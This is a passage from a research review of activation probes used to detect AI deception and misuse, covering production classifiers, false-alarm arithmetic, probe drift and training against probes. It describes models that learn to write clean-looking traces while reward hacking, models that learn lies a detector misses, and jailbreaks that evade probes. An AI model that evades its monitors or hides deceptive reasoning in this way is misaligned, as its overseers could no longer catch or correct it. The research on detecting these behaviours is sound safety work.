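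Hollinsworth and colleagues accept that models may represent different forms of deception differently, citing Natarajan and colleagues, but they draw the opposite practical conclusion, that a general detector needs richer data and a more flexible probe. Their results on agents kept improving as they added training data, up to the full set of about 153,000 examples, with no sign of leveling off. The evidence for more flexible probes is mixed. On Kimi K3, the axial and covariance probes reached an AUROC of 0.98 for sabotage, compared with 0.89 for the linear probes, but on the other large models all four designs were within 0.05 of one another.

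The two studies conflict less than their titles suggest. Natarajan and colleagues never trained a probe on a broad mix of deception. Their "universal" probe used one pair of prompts and about 200 facts, so its modest average performance isn't evidence against a detector trained on 28 families of examples. Their finding that training data hardly matters applies to the subject of the facts, such as whales or history, and not to the situations in which a model deceives. In the scaling experiment by Hollinsworth and colleagues, every training set drew equally on all 28 families, so the experiment shows that more examples from each family help, but not that covering more families does.

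The general detector is also targeted in use, because someone has to choose the follow-up question. On BashArena, a more specific question worked better. A general probe with a specific question may be the best compromise.

A fair comparison would give both approaches the same model, probe design and number of labels, and test them on kinds of deception absent from the general probe's training data. The researchers would have to choose the targeted probe before seeing any test results. The ten collections above could serve as the test, but half of them come from MASK, which would have to be removed from the training data Hollinsworth and colleagues used. A second experiment would spread a fixed number of examples over 7, 14 or 28 families. If performance on an excluded kind kept rising with the number of families, that would favor a general detector. If it leveled off well below a targeted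 probe's performance, that would strongly favor separate probes.

The comparison should also count the false alarms of the whole set of targeted probes. If 16 probes each flag 1% of harmless answers, independently of one another, together they flag

1 − 0.99¹⁶ ≈ 15%.

To keep the total at 1%, each probe could flag only about 0.06%. The true total would be lower than 15% because many of the probes react to the same answers, but the AUROCs still understate the drawback of targeting.

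### What production has taught

Google has deployed probes for Gemini, and Anthropic has tested a probe-based system on live Claude traffic. Both companies' probes detect misuse by users, such as requests for help with cyberattacks or with chemical and biological weapons. Neither is designed to detect deception by the model, which limits what we can learn from them about that task. In misuse, the harmful content is usually somewhere in the text, experts can label it, and the companies can hire people to attack the system. An overseer looking for a model's unstated beliefs has none of these advantages.

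Kramár and colleagues built their test to differ from the training data in several ways. The table gives the share of cyberattack prompts that each detector missed. The "selected probe" is the one with attention over ten-token windows.

| Attack prompts | Similar kind in training data? | Mean-pooled linear probe | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | Yes | 14% | 9% | 9% |
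| Spread over several turns | Yes | 63% | 26% | 14% |
| Buried in very long prompts | No | 99% | 3% | 6% |
| Using known jailbreaks | No | 70% | 2% | 9% |
| Rewritten as stories | No | 48% | 42% | 21% |

Training on a kind of attack was neither necessary nor sufficient for detecting it well. The selected probe did better on long prompts and known jailbreaks, which were new to it, than on conversations that turned malicious over several turns, which were in its training data. The design that handles long prompts well hardly helped with attacks rewritten as stories. Flash caught more of the stories and gradual attacks than the selected probe did, partly because it more readily flagged anything related to security. It raised false alarms on 14% of harmless security questions, compared with 7% for the selected probe.

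Anthropic's system has to judge a response while the model is still writing it, which creates a problem for training. Suppose two conversations begin with the same harmless paragraph and only one of them turns harmful. The labels apply to whole conversations, so ordinary training would push the probe towards a score of 0.5 throughout the shared paragraph. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, deal with this in two steps. They average the probe's raw scores over a sliding window of 16 tokens, and then weight each position's share of the training penalty by

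w_t = exp(z_t) / Σ_s exp(z_s),

where z_t is the averaged score at token t, before the sigmoid. With scores of −4 in the harmless opening and 2 in a harmful passage, and one position of each, the weights are 0.002 and 0.998. The probe can therefore score the opening as harmless at almost no cost. In a conversation that is harmless throughout, the same rule puts most of the penalty on whichever passage came closest to a false alarm.

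The probe was tested on about 7,000 jailbreak attempts by people whose earlier attempts were not in the training data. It did better than a small language model fine-tuned for the task and almost as well as a fine-tuned Claude Haiku 4.5, though it flagged harmless scientific requests more often. Training on more than a quarter of the available examples didn't improve it. Lie detectors, by contrast, improved steadily with more data, perhaps because the jailbreak task was narrower and the probe was linear.

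Unlike most comparisons between probes and text monitors, the study also includes a capable text reader, a fine-tuned Haiku, trained on essentially the same examples as the probe. Averaging the probe's score with Haiku's stopped substantially more attacks than either did alone. The probe's ranking of conversations also agreed less with Haiku's than the two language models' rankings agreed with each other. This is good evidence that a probe can add to a strong text reader, at least for misuse. The researchers tuned the weights in the average on the test data, but equal weights did nearly as well. A more serious concern is that the probe used activations from Claude Sonnet 4, a larger model than Haiku, so some of the gain may come from Sonnet's greater ability to interpret the text. A fine-tuned Sonnet would also have provided that benefit, but with much more compute.

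In the final system, a probe on Claude Sonnet 4.5 screens every conversation and sends suspicious ones to the fine-tuned Haiku. The verdict depends on a weighted sum of both scores, with 55% of the weight on the probe. Anthropic ran the system alongside a month of real traffic, starting in December 2025. The probe sent about 5.5% of the traffic to Haiku, and the full system would have refused 0.05%. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports about 1% extra computation, compared with 23.7% for the company's first classifiers.

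Attackers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the system and found one serious weakness in about 198,000 attempts. No attacker found a jailbreak that worked on all eight target questions. One discovery is too few to establish Cunningham and colleagues' claim that these are the strongest results of any system they tested. An earlier two-stage system without a probe had 5 serious weaknesses in 569,000 attempts. At that rate, 198,000 attempts would find an average of 1.7 serious weaknesses, and would find one or none nearly half the time. The large saving in computation is much better established than the gain in security.

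The results for Gemini don't support, as a general claim, Anthropic's argument that probes are harder to fool because an attacker can control a model's output more easily than its internal representations. Rewriting an attack as a story got it past the selected probe 42% of the time, twice as often as it got past Flash.

### When bad cases are rare

Test sets often contain about as many bad cases as harmless ones, but in use, bad cases may be extremely rare. The share of alarms that are real depends on the recall r, the false-positive rate f and the share of cases that are bad, p:

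share of real alarms = r × p / (r × p + f × (1 − p)).

Suppose a probe catches 94% of bad responses and flags 1% of harmless ones, and one response in 10,000 is bad. In a million responses, the probe would catch 94 of the 100 bad ones and flag 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless ones. Only 94 of its 10,093 alarms, or 0.93%, would be real. The table gives this percentage for the same probe at other rates of bad responses.

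| Bad cases | Real alarms per million responses | False alarms per million responses | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 470,000 | 5,000 | 98.9% |
| 1 in 100 | 9,400 | 9,900 | 48.7% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 940 | 9,990 | 8.6% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 94 | 9,999 | 0.93% |

Even this probe is better than the lie detectors described earlier. Hollinsworth and colleagues report 94% recall for denials about Bird Labs, with a false-positive rate of 2%, or 3% in a comparison of two models making the same denial. At those rates, 0.47% and 0.31% of the alarms, respectively, would be real.

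If one case in 10,000 is bad, the probe can flag at most about one harmless response in 10,600 for at least half of its alarms to be real. When a probe raises no false alarms on n harmless examples, the 95% upper confidence limit on its true false-alarm rate is about 3/n. Ruling out a rate above one in 10,000 therefore takes about 30,000 harmless examples with no false alarms, and those examples must resemble the traffic the probe will see. The SHADE-Arena test of Qwen3.5-397B had 16,896 harmless steps, many of them from the same runs.

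An overseer who blocked every response that set off such a probe would therefore block about a hundred harmless ones for each bad one. The probe is much more useful as a first filter. It cuts a million responses to about 10,000, and each of those is 93 times as likely to be bad as one picked at random from the million. Suppose a slower, more thorough monitor then catches 90% of the bad responses it receives and flags 1% of the harmless ones. That leaves about 85 real alarms and 100 false ones, few enough for people to review. The number of false alarms would probably be higher in practice, because harmless responses that set off the probe may also be more likely to set off the second monitor.

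The second monitor can't recover the six bad cases that the probe missed. The filter's threshold should therefore be low, and how low depends on how many cases the second monitor can read. Anthropic's 5.5% is one such choice. For the same reason, a filter trained on one kind of misbehavior is dangerous if the second monitor sees only what the filter passes on, because the filter may miss an unfamiliar kind of attack that the second monitor might have detected in the text. Sending the second monitor a random sample of the unflagged responses would help reveal such gaps, though very rare cases would seldom appear in the sample.

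Anthropic's interpretability team is similarly cautious about relying on activations. Lindsey writes that Claude Mythos 5.2 can solve far more than earlier Claude models without putting its reasoning into words, which makes it more urgent to monitor activations. Anthropic already runs production monitors based on tools that translate internal activity into text. As of December 2026, the team doesn't consider these tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defense.

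A two-stage system works for misuse because the second monitor can usually confirm the harm by reading the conversation. If a probe flags a lie about a hidden goal, the text may contain no evidence of the lie, and a monitor that reads only the text will clear the response. The system would then discard the cases that justify using a probe. A weighted sum of the two scores, as in Anthropic's system, allows a strong probe score to flag a response even when the text looks harmless, but it also lets through more of the probe's false alarms. To tell real lies from false alarms, an overseer needs evidence from outside the transcript, for example from questioning the model further or rerunning it with the suspected incentive removed.

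## What training does to probes

Developers usually keep training a model after someone has built a probe for it, and each round of training changes the activations. The effect on the probe depends on what the training rewards. Ordinary training, which doesn't involve the probe, can still change how the model encodes what the probe detects. Training that rewards clean-looking traces may teach a model to leave misbehavior out of its text. A held-out probe, which developers don't use in training, can then serve as an independent check. If developers train the model on the probe's score, the model may behave better, or it may improve its score without behaving better.

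### Drift during ordinary training

In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) trained linear probes on the last-prompt-token activations of two open-weight models, updated the models in up to twelve ways, and applied the old probes unchanged. Quantization, which stores a model's weights at lower precision, caused a big drop (a fall in AUROC of at least 0.05) in 1% to 3% of cases, while fine-tuning caused one in 43% to 54%. The table gives medians over all the updates, except in the last column.

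| What the probe detects | AUROC before update | Change in AUROC | Change in recall at 1% false positives | Cases with a big drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 0.946 | −0.024 | −10 points | 36% |
| High-stakes situations | 0.983 | −0.014 | −12 points | 21% |
| Personal information | 0.848 | −0.089 | −7 points | 57% |
| Unsafe requests, as opposed to ones that only sound unsafe | 0.993 | −0.005 | −3 points | 8% |

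For high-stakes situations, AUROC typically fell by 0.014, but recall at a strict threshold fell by 12 percentage points, so an overseer who tracked only AUROC would miss most of the decline.

When Duan retrained the probes on the updated models, they recovered most of the lost performance. The models still encoded the information, but in a different direction. Duan also tested a repair called realignment, which needs no new labels. A researcher runs the old and new models on the same texts and fits a map from the new activations h′ to the old ones h. One way is to choose the matrix A and vector c that minimize

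Σ ‖A h′ + c − h‖².

The old probe then reads A h′ + c instead of h′. Realignment repaired all 111 cases that needed it, by Duan's standard.

That standard concerns AUROC, which does not depend on the alarm threshold. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) set thresholds to flag 1% of harmless prompts, then applied 16 public model updates. In the worst case, the share of harmless prompts flagged rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. Yet AUROC changed by at most 0.0058 in any of their 18 main tests.

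Suppose, for example, that the scores of harmless prompts follow a bell curve and the threshold is 2.33 standard deviations above their average, so that 1% of them exceed it. If an update raises every score by 1.3 standard deviations, for harmful and harmless prompts alike, about 15% of the harmless prompts will exceed the threshold. The AUROC won't change, because the prompts' ranking stays the same.

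Correcting the false-positive rate takes little compute. Shire and Kim rescored stored harmless prompts with the updated model and moved the threshold, which brought the average rate back to between 0.96 and 1.02 times its target in their first nine tests. Realignment with a linear map like the one above left the rate wrong by a factor of more than 1.5 in all 27 tests. They also note that under Duan's standard, a probe is considered repaired if it regains half its lost AUROC or gets back above 0.70. A realigned probe may therefore still need a new threshold.

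Drift can be much faster while a model is still in training. In *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026), the accuracy of probes matched to a model at one point in its training fell to near chance within 1,500 further steps. The paper also describes a worse failure, where even newly trained probes lost accuracy because training had removed the information from the model's activations. Training a new probe therefore helps to tell whether the information has moved or disappeared.

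The stage of training may also matter. Shire and Kim cite a concurrent study that tested frozen probes through the supervised, preference and reinforcement-learning stages of two open models. Most of the loss had occurred by the end of the supervised stage. This is mildly encouraging for probes on reasoning models if the probes are built after that stage, but two models are too few to establish a rule.

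Retraining a probe is harder for some targets than for others. A request for bomb-making instructions is harmful whichever model reads it, so the old labels remain valid after an update. But labels for whether a model has settled on an answer, or is saying something it believes is false, depend on that model's behavior or beliefs. Once training changes those, researchers have to rerun the forced answers or belief checks to get new labels.

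### When training rewards a clean-looking trace

Suppose a developer rewards a coding model for passing its tests and for writing a trace that a monitor approves. The model can earn both rewards by solving problems honestly or by cheating without mentioning it in the trace, and the monitor's score will not distinguish the two.

*When Monitors Fail, the Model Still Knows*, presented at a 2026 workshop of the ICML machine-learning conference, reproduced this problem in open models. One environment used short programming problems that the model could solve honestly, and the other rewarded only hacking. Models trained on both the task and the monitor's approval learned to write harmless-looking traces while continuing to hack. Linear probes on activations from the reasoning still had high recall after the models learned to fool the monitor.

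This result fits the case for held-out probes, because training put pressure on the text and the activations kept information that the monitor no longer found there. But high recall means little without the false-positive rate, and a text classifier trained on the same labels might also have caught the hacking. Where hacking is the only way to earn the reward, a probe may partly detect that an attempt will succeed rather than hacking itself.

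The study also found that hacking separated the model's representations at reasoning tokens from those at answer tokens. A probe trained on one kind of token may therefore do poorly on the other, so overseers should test the probe on the tokens where they will use it.

Developers have also exposed traces to graders by accident. In May 2026, OpenAI disclosed that some of the language models it used to score training attempts had been able to read the traces. The affected grader scored 1.5% of the attempts by GPT-5.4 Thinking, according to Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*. Redwood, a nonprofit AI safety organization, saw OpenAI's account before it was published. OpenAI found the mistake using a new system that scans training runs for it.

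OpenAI gave two main reasons to think the damage was small. Access to the traces had no easily measured effect on the graders' scores, and the models' monitorability score, a measure developed by Guan and colleagues, stayed fairly constant over the affected training. OpenAI repeated the training for GPT-5.4 Instant, but not for GPT-5.4 Thinking, and found no effect on the score.

Redwood Research mostly agrees with OpenAI's conclusion but describes a possibility that this evidence can't exclude. Suppose the model mentions a power-seeking goal in 0.1% of the affected attempts, and the grader lowers its score only in those. The share of all attempts with a lower score would be

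0.015 × 0.001 = 0.000015,

or 15 in a million. The average effect on scores would be too small to notice, but in a very large training run it might still teach the model to stop mentioning the goal. If nothing else in its traces changed, the monitorability score would stay the same. OpenAI staff told the reviewer that they thought this unlikely. The reviewer put the chance that the training had suppressed mentions of such goals, or of something similarly concerning, at perhaps 3%.

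OpenAI also deliberately rewarded certain features of traces, such as confidence, in experiments to see how much training it took to change them. All but one of these experiments affected more samples than the accident had in any released model. Redwood Research finds this convincing for the features OpenAI tested, but notes that rare mentions of bad goals might respond to training at a different rate.

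Neither of OpenAI's main arguments involves activations. A held-out probe could add a check if researchers had trained it to detect the goal itself rather than the words that express it. They could run it on versions of the model from before and after the affected training. If mentions of the goal disappeared but the probe's signal stayed, that would be evidence of suppression. If both disappeared, the goal might be gone or the probe might have drifted, and training a new probe would help distinguish these cases.

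Anthropic has made the same kind of mistake. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports at least two independent incidents at the company, and that the mistake affected about 8% of training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview. Preventing these accidents would not guarantee honest traces. The review of OpenAI's account notes that rewarding only a model's outputs can still change how it writes its traces, as happened in Yan and Hewitt's word-limit task. A model trained on an earlier model's outputs may also inherit that model's habits.

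### What changes when the score is a reward

A developer can train with a probe by putting its score in the loss or in the reward. Training reduces a loss by following its gradient with respect to the model's weights. For a linear probe with score s = w·h + b, that gradient passes through the activation h, so training can lower the score by changing h even if the model's words stay the same.

Reinforcement learning uses the score differently. The model samples a response y to a prompt x, including its trace, and receives a reward R(y). In the basic policy-gradient method, training then moves the weights in the direction

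R(y) ∇_θ log π_θ(y | x),

averaged over many responses. Here π_θ(y | x) is the probability the model gives to the response, and ∇_θ log π_θ(y | x) is the direction that raises the logarithm of this probability fastest. A reward of 2 gives a push twice as large as a reward of 1, and a negative reward makes the response less likely.

A developer might set

R(y) = task score − λ s(y),

where λ determines how much the probe's score counts. The score only changes the number that multiplies the gradient. Training never differentiates through the probe, so it gets no information about how to move an activation to lower the score. It can make a low-scoring response more likely, but it has no direct incentive to produce the same response with different activations.

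If the probe reads the model in training, R also depends on θ, and the exact gradient of the expected reward has two terms:

E[R(y) ∇_θ log π_θ(y | x)] + E[∇_θ R(y)].

Policy-gradient training leaves out the gradient of the reward with respect to the model's parameters. If the probe reads a frozen copy of the model, that gradient is zero, because the probe's score depends only on the text.

Reinforcement learning can find successful behavior without a gradient through the reward, which is why developers use it for tasks such as passing software tests. If some lies earn a high reward because the probe misses them, training will make those lies more likely. The activations can also drift as the weights change, even when nothing directly pushes them away from the probe. Models trained specifically to evade probes have sometimes succeeded.

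How far training can amplify a rare undetected lie depends partly on how strongly it holds the model to its original behavior. Developers often subtract a penalty of β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the model's response probabilities have moved from those of the original model π₀. With this penalty, the ideal result of training is

π(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) exp(R(y) / β).

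Suppose the original model gives one undetected lie for every 10,000 honest answers, and the lie earns 1 more in reward than an honest answer. Training multiplies the odds of the lie by e^(1/β). This gives about 1.5 undetected lies per 100 honest answers with β = 0.2, and about 220 with β = 0.1. Real training may stop well short of this ideal, but a modest change in the penalty can determine whether undetected lies remain rare.

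### When lie detectors in training produce honesty

Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, tested how these influences combine. They built about 65,000 pairs of truthful and deceptive answers. The deceptive answers are contextual falsehoods, meaning they contradict information in the prompt. In one prompt, an app has recommended unsuitable content to children, and its finance chief asks whether anything unusual has happened.

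The researchers trained a logistic-regression detector on 5% of the examples and used it to help label the rest. A truthful response scored 1, a detected lie −1 and an undetected lie 2. This scoring imitates a developer's cheaper human raters, who prefer a pleasing lie unless the detector flags it. The researchers then trained versions of Llama 3.1 8B on the resulting preferences.

The outcome depended on the detector's accuracy. Models trained against the detector with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement-learning method, lied in about 8% of their answers when it caught 95% of lies and in 93% when it caught 57%. The deception rate rose abruptly, exceeding 85% once the detector caught less than roughly 70% to 75% of lies.

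The reward values alone would not predict such an early change. If a detector catches a share d of lies, an average lie earns

2(1 − d) − d = 2 − 3d.

This exceeds the reward of 1 for telling the truth only when d is below one third. At 70% detection, a model that lied indiscriminately would earn an average of −0.1 per lie. The models that lied must therefore have learned to favor lies that the detector missed, as the reply to the policy-gradient argument predicts.

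A stronger KL penalty reduced lying toward zero when the detector caught about 70% of lies, but mattered much less when it caught about 90%. The training method mattered too. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from a fixed set of preferred and rejected answers, kept deception below 25% at realistic detection rates. GRPO scores answers the model has just produced, so the model has far more opportunity to find lies that the detector misses.

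Cundy and Gleave recommend detectors that catch more than 90% of lies, strong regularization toward an honest model, methods with limited exploration, and separate held-out monitoring. In one of their deceptive models, many lies scored below the detector's threshold but well above ordinary truthful answers. A lower threshold would have caught more of them but also caused more false alarms. An auditor should therefore check how the scores have shifted as well as count the alarms.

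Two features of the experiment limit how far its results apply. Undetected lies received a higher reward than honest answers, so the models had a constant incentive to find lies the detector missed. That incentive is weaker where honest answers receive at least as much reward. The models also had at most 8 billion parameters. Cundy and Gleave expect detectors to work better on larger models, but also expect larger models to learn from fewer undetected lies.

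### Rewards from a frozen copy

In *Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026), Goodfire used probes to reward Gemma 3 12B for correcting its own factual errors. One pair of probes found factual claims in the model's long answers and estimated which were false. The model could then keep, withdraw or correct each suspect claim. Another pair of probes scored the withdrawals and corrections, and a language model checked that they were readable and on topic. The reward was the product of the three scores.

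The reward probes read activations from a frozen copy of the original model as it processed text from the model being trained. *Breaking the Solver Bottleneck* (2026), which trains a model to generate training tasks, explains that the purpose of such a design is to make the reward depend on the generated text and not on the trained model's changing activations.

In the headline result, the trained model produced 58% fewer hallucinations than the original model when it ran with the probing harness, which finds suspect claims and inserts corrections, and chose among 32 attempts at each correction. Of every 100 hallucinations by the original model, 10 disappeared because the trained model made fewer errors by itself. Another 35 disappeared because inserted corrections affected the rest of the answer, perhaps by making the model more careful. The corrections directly resolved another 13.

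Without inserting corrections into the ongoing answer, the total reduction was 31%. The original model did about as well with the harness and inserted corrections but no reinforcement learning. Much of the benefit therefore came from using the probes while the model wrote. Goodfire's web page *Large Language Models* gives the 58% figure without mentioning the harness.

The trained model made an average of 63.4 checkable claims per answer, compared with 63.6 for the original, so it did not reduce its errors by saying less. The probe rewards cost an estimated $3,818 for the first 300 training steps, compared with about $344,000 for a Gemini 2.5 Pro grader with web search. But the same Gemini grading setup had labeled the probes' training data and counted the final errors, so its mistakes could have inflated the result. Prasad and colleagues reduced this risk by checking samples by hand.

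After training, Prasad and colleagues ran the reward probes on the trained model's own activations instead of the frozen copy's, and the probes chose corrections equally well. This is evidence against harmful drift, but training lasted only 360 steps, and they warn that further optimization could change the result. The task also made honesty fairly easy, because a model that didn't know the right fact could withdraw the claim.

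In *Drop the Act*, Parekh and Goyal applied a frozen-copy reward to reasoning traces. Their probe estimates how much of a trace comes after the model has committed to an answer. The model in training writes a trace, the frozen copy reads it, and the probe averages its scores over the steps. If the average p̄ is at or above a threshold τ, the response gets no reward:

r̃ = r if p̄ < τ, and 0 otherwise.

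GRPO compares each response with others to the same prompt. It subtracts the group's average reward and divides by the standard deviation to get an advantage, which then takes the place of R in the policy gradient. For a flagged response, the method also sets the advantage to zero. In an invented group of four, three responses are correct and the probe flags one of those:

| Response | Reward before filter | Flagged? | Advantage without filter | Advantage with filter |
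|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | No | +0.58 | +1 |
| 2 | 1 | Yes | +0.58 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | No | +0.58 | +1 |
| 4 | 0 | No | −1.73 | −1 |

The filter removes the flagged response's influence on training, without directly penalizing it, and steers the model more strongly toward the other correct responses. A probe is useless for this kind of training if it gives every response about the same reward, however well it classifies held-out examples. *Breaking the Solver Bottleneck* therefore recommends measuring how much the reward varies across a model's responses before training begins.

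On competitive programming problems, the filter reduced the share of traces that the probe counted as performative from 26.7% to 7.6%. GPT-4.1, which judged the traces without seeing the probe's scores, rated 73% of them free of such padding, up from 49%. Penalizing length instead shortened the traces but raised the performative share to 37.4%.

The other results are much weaker. On grade-school mathematics, the reported reduction of about 100% was a fall from three traces in 500 (0.6%) to none. On MMLU-Redux, the rate fell from eight traces (1.6%) to four (0.8%). The tool-use test had only 68 cases, and the rate fell from 52.7% to 46.8%, with overlapping confidence intervals. Each condition had only one training run, so the intervals don't include variation between runs.

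For code, the claim that accuracy held up depends on how Parekh and Goyal measured it. Their main figure compares the best sampled accuracy reached during training, which was 37% with the filter and 30% without it. Under greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely next token, the final models solved 24 of 131 problems (18.3%) with the filter and 28 (21.4%) without it. The four-problem difference could easily be chance, but it provides no evidence that the filter improved accuracy.

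*Drop the Act* also ran new forced-answer tests on code from the trained model to check whether the frozen probe still worked. The probe's AUROC was 1.000 before, during and after training. The same probe had scored only 0.928 on held-out examples before training, so the new test may have been easier. Better evidence comes from a new probe trained on the updated model's own activations, which measured a performative share of 6.9%, close to the frozen probe's 7.6%.

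### Training through a probe that keeps changing

*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026), from researchers in Zurich and Tübingen, took the approach that the policy-gradient argument avoids. It put the probe's score in the loss and differentiated through it. For a linear probe with score z(h), positive for unwanted behavior, each token adds

max(0, 1 + z(h))

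to the loss. A token with a score of 0.5 adds 1.5, and one with a score of −1 or less adds nothing. A KL penalty limits changes to ordinary answers.

This failed with frozen probes. In the harmfulness experiments, the probe loss fell to zero while harmful compliance stayed high. Updating the probe after every change to the model, using the same labeled examples but the model's current activations, reduced harmful answers. It also raised the honesty score of the reasoning model Qwen3-14B on 100 MASK prompts from 0.47 to between 0.63 and 0.75, depending on the probe design, and hardly changed the model's performance on general tests.

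The reduction in harm had odd side effects, because a probe can penalize a bad answer without specifying what should replace it. The trained models almost never refused outright. When asked how to make a bomb, one gave a recipe for chicken fajitas, which it called a "bomb dish". Many other responses were garbled. Models trained for honesty, however, still gave coherent and relevant answers.

Newly trained linear probes could still detect both properties after training. Their AUROC was 0.85 to 0.90 for harmfulness and 0.98 to 0.99 for dishonesty, close to the values for the original models. This is good evidence that training did not erase these distinctions. But the main test used held-out examples from the same collection used for the training probes, so it does not establish that a probe would catch the lies an auditor cares about, which are those the model still tells under pressure.

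### The dispute over training on internals

In 2025, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz popularized the phrase "the most forbidden technique" for training against the tools that people use to inspect a model's thinking. Some people want developers to avoid training on activations so that they remain an independent test. They argue that developers who train on answers can still inspect the trace, and that developers who also train on the trace can still inspect the activations. If developers train on the activations too, they have nothing else to inspect. If a probe then stops firing, they can't tell whether the model has become honest or the probe has stopped working.

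Those wary of training on internals also worry about incentives. A probe reward that appears to eliminate reward hacking would be commercially useful, and developers might adopt it before anyone had shown that their other checks still worked. On this view, the burden of proof falls on those who want to do such training.

Proponents of training on some internal signals while holding out others reply that all alignment training relies on imperfect measures. Human ratings and automatic graders can also reward behavior that only looks good, yet nobody proposes to stop using them. A model's internals also provide many possible measures, so developers could train on one probe and audit with others that use different training data, layers or designs, as well as with decoders that describe activations in words. *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity* (Wehner and Fritz, 2025) adds that probes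 can reward a good internal process as well as a good output, but acknowledges that a monitor may become unreliable once it is a training target.

It is easier to keep a check out of training with probes than with trace monitors. If training teaches a model to leave a plan out of its trace, a new monitor reading the same text may find nothing. After training against one probe, researchers can fit another to the new activations, and such probes still worked in the experiments above. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* treats this as evidence against a blanket ban on training against probes and calls for more experiments on the benefits and risks. Its results weaken the claim that training on internals must destroy later checks, but they come from models of up to 14 billion parameters and far less training than a frontier model receives.

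A related disagreement is whether to update the probe during training. Updating made the training much more effective in that study. A skeptic could object that repeated updates push the model to become unreadable to any probe of that kind, whereas a frozen probe puts pressure on only one direction. Fresh linear probes still worked after training with updates, so this loss of readability did not occur in those experiments. Longer training with repeated checks would be a better test.

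Researchers disagree most about how independent a held-out probe is. Two linear probes trained on the same examples at neighboring layers will probably miss many of the same lies. If training makes those lies more common, both probes will show an improvement. A held-out check is more informative if it uses different evidence, such as a behavioral test or a probe trained on another kind of deception. Researchers could measure independence by training a model against one probe and recording how much each of the others deteriorates.

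Developers also have to limit how they use the held-out result. Suppose they train ten versions of a model, discard nine because a held-out probe flags them, and release the tenth. They never used the probe for gradients or rewards, but they did use it to select the model. The tenth version may be the most honest, or it may tell lies that the probe misses. Only a check that wasn't used in the selection can help tell which.
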